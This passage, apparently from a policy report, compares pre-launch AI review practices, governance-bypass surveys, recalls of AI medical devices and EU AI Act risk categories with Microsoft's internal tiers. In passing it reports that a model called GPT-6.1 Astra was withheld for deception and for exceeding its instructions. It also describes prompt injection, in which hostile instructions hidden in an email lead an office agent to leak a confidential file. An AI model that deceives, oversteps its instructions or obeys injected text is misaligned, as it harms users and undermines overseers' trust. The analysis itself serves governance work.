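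After a public launch, outsiders can at least test the model, as SplxAI did with GPT-4.1. With an internal model, they depend on the lab to report an incident or give them access. OpenAI's decision to bring in outside assessors should help, because the assessors may find problems that never reached a customer.

### Launches that bypass review

Some launches get too little review because the team bypasses the process. A survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) suggests that this is common. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026), a summary of the survey, reports that 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

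*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a post by a consultant, describes a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Almost all (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems, and about half of those using or piloting agents had not updated their governance to cover agents. More than a third (36%) had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.

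The 47% may be a share of all 202 respondents, in which case about 95 people reported a bypass. Neely's wording could also mean 47% of the 91% whose companies were using or piloting agents, which would be about 86 people, or 43% of the sample. Even if EY sampled at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

The larger problem is that the question concerns organizations, not launches. Suppose that every company in the survey made n AI launches, and that each launch had the same independent chance q of bypassing review. The share of companies with at least one bypass would be

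1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For this to equal 47%, q would have to be about 6% if each company had made ten launches, but only about 0.6% if each had made 100. The survey result could therefore reflect either a serious breakdown or occasional exceptions. Respondents may also not know about every bypass, which would make the true figure higher. A team that bypassed "governance" might have skipped a safety review or only the purchasing department's approval.

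EY sells services that help companies account for their AI systems, which it advertises in *Know Your AI* (2023), so it benefits from a finding that nearly half of large companies evade their own controls. The number may still be right. Executives have a reason to play down such behavior, and Google's reliability engineers had seen teams do the same thing years earlier.

The survey also found that 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a second, formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. However, EY sells this kind of review too, and a reviewer who looks hard enough will nearly always find something to improve. In a separate survey, 26% of business executives said that an audit had caught a public-facing AI mistake (Corporate Compliance Insights, *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake*, 2026). That is more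 telling, because the mistake had already got past whatever review came before release. Neither survey includes the number of launches reviewers had to examine to find these problems.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine offers the closest thing to data on outcomes. The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This resembles a fast track that reuses an earlier approval. The route doesn't require a prospective test on people, which would follow patients forward in time. The FDA keeps a public database of recalls, so researchers can compare how much evidence a device had with whether it was later recalled.

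Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 44 were for devices that worked slowly or stopped working. After adjusting for year of clearance, medical specialty and type of manufacturer, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Because recalls are rare, this means that they were nearly three times as likely to be recalled.

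A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices and estimated the hazard of recall, the rate at which recalls occur among devices not yet recalled.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren, Fraser and Caiani |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with a recall | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
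| Devices with weak evidence | No reported clinical validation | Missing information about clinical studies |
| Comparison group | Devices tested on past data or in a prospective trial | Devices with published clinical studies |
| Estimated difference | 2.8 times the odds of recall | 1.39 times the hazard of recall |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The second interval includes 1, so the newer study is compatible with no difference, as well as with the 2.8 in the first study. Ren, Fraser and Caiani used a statistical method that pulls small or uncertain effects toward zero, which may explain part of the gap. Together, the studies make it likely that devices with less evidence have more recalls, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

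Other figures in the 2025 study should be read with caution. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. But many AI devices are new, and a young group of devices will seem to fail early because later recalls haven't had time to happen. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could not have reached its fifth year by November 2024. The affected devices also averaged three recalls each, and one fault can produce several.

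Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing these companies to launch quickly. It is at least as plausible that public companies sell more units, hear more complaints and have larger departments for handling them. A small company with few customers might never discover the same fault, so the recall count partly measures how much scrutiny a device gets.

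This is also the main difficulty in using recalls to judge review. A missing validation report doesn't prove that nobody tested the device, because the researchers could only use public documents. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labeled as recalls, although an update is the obvious way to fix an AI product. Even this incomplete record has no public equivalent for chatbots and office assistants. If AI companies had to report serious faults to one database, along with each launch's risk tier, researchers could repeat these studies for ordinary AI products.

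### From known cases to rates

The public learned about the GPT-4o case because users noticed the model's behavior, and about the Gemini 2.5 Pro case because reporters looked for a missing document. An under-reviewed launch that caused no harm, or harm that was hard to notice, would not come to light in these ways. The companies in these cases also don't publish incidents by risk tier. The public record is therefore enough to identify kinds of failure, but not to calculate how often small updates fail compared with flagship models.

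It also under-represents launches that turned out well. A company has little reason to announce that a second look at a minor update found nothing, and few journalists would report it. Microsoft's check of MAI-Image-2, which found the earlier model's safeguards still adequate, is an exception. GPT-4.1's mixed scores make it neither a clear success nor a clear failure. Most low-tier launches are probably harmless, but a few examples, good or bad, can't show whether that is true.

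Even a full count of incidents by tier would be easy to misread. Under its lenient form, the invented firm from the queueing example fully reviews 117 high-risk launches a year and fast-tracks 13. Suppose a full review catches the danger in 80% of high-risk launches, and every danger it misses leads to an incident.

| | Full review | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Launches per year | 315 | 2,285 |
| Incidents per year | about 23 | 13 |
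| Incidents per 100 launches | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Incidents per 100 high-risk launches | 20 | 100 |

Full review prevents four out of five incidents among the launches that need it, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show that full review is the problem. The last row alone also doesn't justify moving reviewers to the fast track. So few fast-tracked launches are dangerous that a full review of a randomly chosen one would prevent an incident only about once in 220 tries. A second, equally effective review of a top-tier launch would prevent one about once in 17 tries.

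The second review would probably do worse than that, since it might have the same blind spots as the first. Random checks of the fast track would be a better use of time only if the second review caught fewer than about 6% of the dangers that the first one missed. A company can make these checks more useful by choosing which fast-tracked launches to check, for example updates that change a model's training or give an agent new tools.

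If real companies resemble this firm, extra hours of review may be most valuable for launches that already get the most review, such as a flagship model whose outside testers had eight days. Those hours should go to a different kind of test or a different group of people, because GPT-4o's reviewers could have repeated their automated tests for another month and still approved the update.

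## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems and how company tiers compare

A company can change the risk tiers it sets for itself, as Anthropic and Google did with their rules for testing models, but the EU AI Act fixes some tiers in law. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer that uses a hiring tool, has fewer duties.

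The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, while Microsoft also considers what a product can do and how people might misuse it. Both would put a tool that ranks job applicants in a high tier, but they can put a companion chatbot in very different tiers.

### The Act's four categories

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

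The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added this ban to the Act. The ban covers general image generators as well as apps built to make such images. A company may not market a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the generator's design and the company has not built in reasonable safeguards. A company can hardly know whether its safeguards are good enough without testing them, so in practice the ban requires some review before launch.

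The next level is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. The first, in Article 6(1) of the Act, applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product. AI in a surgical robot is an example.

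The second route, in Article 6(2), depends on a list of uses in Annex III. The uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under this route only if its specific use is listed. For example, the list includes software that ranks job applicants but not software that only looks for discriminatory wording in job ads.

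The 2026 amendments narrowed the first route. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This settles only some of appliedAI's doubts about software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance. A late warning is an inconvenience if it concerns a coffee machine but could kill someone if it concerns an elevator's brakes. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

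Systems in the third category are subject to transparency duties. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), these duties began on August 2, 2026, with a grace period until December 2 for marking the output of systems already on the market. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on July 20. Companies therefore had less than two weeks to apply the guidelines before the duties began.

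Everything else has almost no duties under the Act, although companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### What the 2026 delay changed

The high-risk duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028.

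The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonized" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). The bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

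The delay also enlarges a loophole for older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start doesn't have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. But systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A company with a CV-ranking tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then leave the design alone. If it rebuilt the tool in 2028 to remove a bias, it might have to meet all the high-risk requirements at once. It could avoid those requirements by leaving the bias in place, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply. The loophole spares providers from all having to reassess old products on the same day, which would create a huge queue, but it rewards companies for not improving those products. Lawmakers could have set a later deadline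 for all older systems, as they did for public authorities.

### The separate track for general-purpose models

The four categories apply to AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

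Some of these models also pose "systemic risk", which means that their abilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

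The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its definition does not let officials decide case by case. The European rule is a good pattern for an intake question, because a factual answer sets the starting tier and an expert can then correct it.

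Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and includes a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the provider found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and the provider must know of no difference in its design, behavior or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk. The provider can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise calls for.

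This saves scarce testers for models that are really new. The condition about behavior matters most, because quick ability tests alone could miss the problems with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for deception and for exceeding its instructions. The phrase "know of" is the weak point, since a developer that has tested a new model only lightly may know of no difference because it hasn't looked for one.

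Marcelin notes that following the code does not give a provider the legal presumption that comes with a harmonized standard, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the models, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

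A company that builds a product on its own model has to go through both tracks. A careful evaluation of the model doesn't determine whether the product is high-risk, just as Google's launch forum for models doesn't replace its reviews of applications.

### The Article 6(3) exemption, step by step

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk category if the system has only a minor role in a sensitive decision, as many do. The exemption works as a fast track, and the provider decides whether its own product qualifies.

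The first step is to confirm that the system's use is on the Annex III list. Safety components and other systems that are high-risk through product law can't use the exemption.

The provider then checks four conditions. The system needs to meet only one of them:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter is one example.
- **It improves work that a person has already finished.** It might flag contradictions in a written decision, but it may not replace the decision with a different one.
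- **It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** It may prompt a proper human review of a finished assessment but may not change the assessment by itself.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** For example, it might find the legal provisions that an official needs in a benefits case, without evaluating the case.

A system that makes value judgments usually doesn't meet the first condition. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of software that files the documents in a visa application. The software can qualify if it only scans the documents and puts them in fixed folders, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful", because that could influence the officer.

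The Commission also says that there is no separate test of how much harm a system might do. A system that meets one of the conditions can leave the high-risk category even though some risk remains. This makes the exemption easier to apply than a judgment about severity, but it assumes that a narrow task can't do much damage, which is often wrong. For example, a system that detects duplicate benefit claims has a narrow task, but if it wrongly flags a claim, the claimant may get no money for weeks. The Commission would probably answer that a system with such an effect on the outcome doesn't qualify, since it wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

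A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, the third condition can apply to AI that an employer uses to look for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, if the data is anonymous. But if the software also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions, it profiles them and stays high-risk. Grouping people by age or height without drawing any conclusion about them is not necessarily profiling.

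A provider that still qualifies must document its reasoning before launch. The document must state the system's purpose and explain why the system is on the Annex III list, which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. Authorities can ask to see it at any time.

The last step is registration in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the European Parliament and the national governments refused, according to Cooley. They shortened the entry instead. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, it now contains the provider's details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition that the provider relies on. The older text, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, also required a short summary of the provider's reasons and a list of the countries where the system was offered.

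The summary was the more useful of the two deleted items. Without it, an outsider can see that a company claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task" but not why. Some required summaries might have been as empty as the sentence that the US Justice Department repeated in 32 inventory entries, but outsiders could have noticed such repetition and treated it as a warning sign.

A larger gap concerns systems that providers decide fall outside Annex III altogether. Those providers don't have to document an Article 6(3) assessment or register anything. A company with a borderline product therefore has less paperwork, and leaves no public trace, if it argues that Annex III doesn't cover the product instead of claiming an exemption. Authorities can still investigate, but they first need to hear about the product.

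Article 6 does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies use the exemption. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission extended the consultation on the guidelines to July 23, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

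### Who checks a system before launch

Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. They compare their quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that the system complies, and register it. No regulator has to approve the launch. The Act also does not require the people who check the system to be independent of the people who built it, as Microsoft's red team is.

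This avoids a queue at a government office, but the provider still needs enough qualified staff. It also leaves regulators to find mistakes after release. National market surveillance authorities can reassess a system's category and order its provider to comply. The AI Office has this role when the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with exceptions for areas such as medical devices and courts. It can demand documents, inspect offices and impose daily penalties. If a national authority asks it to investigate such a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

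Some systems need a check by a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess products. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need this check. Their providers may do the check themselves if they fully apply harmonized standards, so the shortage of standards could mean that more of them need a notified body. For AI in products, the need for a notified body depends on the product's own safety law. If that law lets a manufacturer follow standards instead of using a notified body, the manufacturer can still do so after adding AI, provided that it also follows standards for all the AI requirements.

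Medical devices show what can happen when a new law sends many products to notified bodies at once. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in 2021, required new certificates even for devices already certified under earlier rules. In January 2023, when the European Commission proposed allowing more time, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. If they had then issued 200 certificates a month and received no new applications, the remaining ones would have taken about two and a half years.

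Lack of staff was only one cause. Some applications had only just arrived, and incomplete files from manufacturers can delay a review regardless of staffing. But in March 2023, lawmakers considered the shortage serious enough to extend the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for many others. The extension let many patients keep access to devices they needed, but it also let old devices stay on sale longer without a check under the stricter rules.

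Under those extended deadlines, notified bodies will be finishing certificates for older devices as the AI duties for medical products begin in August 2028. Few organizations can assess both a device and the AI inside it. The amending regulation is meant to prevent a second backlog by letting a body apply once for authorization under both laws. For 18 months from July 27, 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them if they have shown they meet certain requirements.

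That temporary permission ends about six months before the duties start. It will help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but most may wait until close to the deadline, when the bodies will need their full authorization. Queues grow much longer when applications arrive together, so the EU could shorten them by giving manufacturers a reason to apply early.

### Four products under the Act and Microsoft's criteria

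The table shows how the two approaches differ on particular products. The Act's results follow the Commission's draft guidelines. The Microsoft results apply the company's published criteria to imagined products, except for Copilot Cowork, whose result comes from its actual review.

| Product | EU AI Act | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool that ranks applicants | High-risk, with a check by the provider | Sensitive Use review, because of the effect on life opportunities |
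| Meeting summarizer | Not high-risk if it only summarizes and its provider excludes high-risk uses | Ordinary requirements for that kind of release |
| Text-based companion chatbot | Transparency duties | Sensitive Interactions Policy, and probably Sensitive Use review |
| Office agent | Depends on how the provider describes its purpose | Sensitive Use review for Copilot Cowork |

The CV-screening tool is the easiest case. A system that scores applicants or produces a "top five" is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Under the Act, a provider can't move a system to a lower category just by adding a human to the process. The European Commission reasons that the ranking still influences the decision because it is the recruiter's main source of information.

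Small changes to a product can still change whether it is exempt. The Commission would exempt software that organizes incoming CVs in a database for recruiters to search, but not a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches CV databases and produces a shortlist. If the first tool sorts its search results by how well each person matches the query, it does much of what the second does. The draft doesn't resolve whether it would then still be exempt. The draft also describes the first tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, an error that the final version should correct.

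The classification also depends on who receives the output. Software that compares a CV with a job ad and advises the applicant on how to improve the CV is not high-risk, because the employer never sees the advice. A very similar tool would be high-risk if an employer used it to reject applicants.

**The meeting summarizer** is usually harmless. If it only reports what people said, Annex III does not list its use. It may have to mark its summaries as AI-generated, although the Act exempts standard editing and output that doesn't substantially change the material the user supplied.

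New features could move the summarizer to any level of the Act. If it scored employees on their contributions to meetings, it would be evaluating their performance, which is a high-risk use. If it inferred their emotions from their voices, it would be illegal in a workplace except for medical or safety reasons. Even without a new feature, an employer could use the summarizer for job interviews. A factual record of the applicant's answers may not count as an evaluation, but a list of "strengths and weaknesses" probably would.

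At Microsoft, a plain summarizer would meet none of the three Sensitive Use criteria. The version that scores employees could affect their careers, so it would qualify as a Sensitive Use. But the company would have to notice the scoring feature, which depends on the questions on its intake form.

**The companion chatbot** shows the largest difference. None of the eight areas in Annex III covers friendship or emotional support, so a text-based companion has no high-risk duties. The provider still has to make clear that the user is talking to AI, and it can't use the kinds of harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people that the Act bans. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy requires more, including safeguards for young people and measures against emotional entanglement. A foreseeable psychological injury would also meet one of the criteria for Sensitive Use review.

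A voice feature could change a companion's classification under the Act. Outside workplaces and schools, software that recognizes emotions from biometric data is high-risk. The Commission counts a person's voice as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. Its text example is software that analyzes an article's tone, and the same reasoning should apply to chat messages. A companion that detects sadness in someone's voice would therefore be high-risk and might need assessment by a notified body, while one that infers it from a typed message such as "I cried all day" would not.

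The distinction exists because people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices, and because software that reads faces or voices can be used on someone who has never agreed to talk to it. But for a lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot every night, the danger is much the same whether the conversation is spoken or typed. The fixed categories cover the intrusive reading of faces and voices but not the risk that worries most people about this product.

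**The office agent** is the hardest to classify because it can do so many things. Sending emails and arranging meetings are not on the Annex III list, and the Commission would exempt even software that schedules job interviews. But a manager might also ask the agent to read 200 applications and invite the best five people.

Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. A one-sentence exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the system to choose applicants.

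Taken literally, this would make many general assistants high-risk, since few companies advertise an assistant by listing what it shouldn't do. Most providers will presumably add the same exclusions to their manuals, contracts and sales materials. This would change the product's legal category without changing the software, so it would do little unless it stopped customers from using an unsuitable tool to choose employees.

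A customer that ignores an exclusion takes on the provider's duties if it changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help the customer with documents and technical access, unless it clearly said that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. An exclusion can therefore relieve the provider of both its original duties and the duty to help. The manager with 200 applications may not know that the employer has become responsible for a high-risk AI system.

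The Commission also prevents providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into modules and claiming an exemption for each. For example, a hiring agent might have one module that reads CVs, one that compares them and one that books interviews. If together they influence who gets the job, the whole combination is high-risk.

Microsoft didn't need to settle any of this before reviewing Copilot Cowork, because the agent's capabilities were enough to justify a review. Its reviewers considered the danger of hostile instructions hidden in an email, which could make an agent leak a confidential file whether or not it is used for hiring, credit or any other purpose in Annex III. Cowork asks for approval before it sends anything, which is a sensible protection against this. Under the Act, asking for the same approval would not remove a hiring agent from the high-risk category.

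### How the two systems compare

Microsoft's rules are the best documented, so the table uses them as the example of company tiers. Other companies' rules differ.

| | EU AI Act | Microsoft's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| What gets classified | Systems, by intended purpose, and general-purpose models, by compute or capability | Releases of models, platforms and applications, by type, capability, use and foreseeable misuse |
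| Who decides | The provider, although an authority can correct it later | The product team's answers and routing software, with the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive cases |
| What a change triggers | A new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system | A new case when a team reports, for example, a different model or new capability |
| What becomes public | A database entry for most high-risk and exempted systems | Yearly totals and selected examples |
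| What misclassification costs | An order to comply, and possibly a fine | Too little or too much testing, with no published penalty |

The usual maximum fine for breaking a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The amending regulation extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either an annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €4.5 million.

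The draft guidelines mention penalties for misclassification when a provider chose the wrong category to get around the rules. If the mistake was honest, an authority can just order the provider to comply. This is fair to a company that struggled with unclear terms, but it means an authority has to show why the company misclassified its system. The evidence from federal inventories and New York's hiring law suggests this is hard. The written assessment for an exemption should help, because an authority can compare the company's reasoning with what it told its customers.

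Neither system catches every change, because each relies on someone recognizing that a change matters: the provider under the Act, or the team filling in a company's internal form. For example, a software update that replaces the model in a hiring tool may or may not be a substantial modification under the Act, depending on how it affects the results.

### The case for fixed categories and for flexible ones

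Fixed categories give competing companies the same minimum requirements. If one provider of hiring software has to test for bias, so do its rivals, and a careful company doesn't lose sales by testing. Anthropic's reason for weakening its commitment to pause was that careless competitors might continue. A law can reduce that problem, but only where it applies.

Fixed categories are also harder to weaken quietly. The EU postponed the high-risk duties, but it had to publish a proposal, negotiate it and hold votes. The Commission's plan to end the registration of exempted systems failed in that process. Google and Anthropic only had to publish new versions of their policies, and nobody outside the companies had a vote. Neither a product team at Microsoft nor a member of the public can ask a court to review a decision by the Office of Responsible AI.

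The main arguments for flexible tiers are speed and coverage. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the Act's last high-risk duties will apply in 2028. Microsoft's Emerging Technologies program doesn't have to wait for a formal policy. A list of sensitive uses written in 2021 was unlikely to include much about agents that read someone's email.

The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses without a full new law, unless Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. But Article 7 allows additions only within the eight existing areas. Companion chatbots have no obvious place in any of them, so making them high-risk would probably take new legislation. That can happen fairly quickly, as it did with the ban on AI that creates sexual images without consent. The Commission proposed the amending regulation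 in November 2025, Parliament added the ban during the negotiations, and it took effect about a year after the proposal. However, the ban had unusually wide support, and a rule on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence would be harder to define.

Companies can also use flexibility to review less. Meta moved many decisions from people to software, and OpenAI did not treat GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. Both choices may have been reasonable, but outsiders had little basis for judging them. The Act is stronger here, at least on paper, because a provider must be able to defend its classification to someone outside the company.

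A company could combine the two approaches by making every high-risk use in Annex III a trigger for full review, before considering exemptions, and keeping its own criteria for everything else. Treating "not high-risk under the AI Act" as "low-risk" would be a serious mistake, because it would send the companion chatbot, and perhaps Copilot Cowork, to the fast track.

If the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications are high-risk held for the invented firm's 2,600 launches a year, such a trigger would send between 2.5 and 7.5 launches a week to full review, out of the ten the firm can complete. At the upper end, only 2.5 reviews a week would remain for dangerous launches that the law doesn't list. The firm could do fewer full reviews by letting minor updates to a hiring tool rely on the tool's earlier review.
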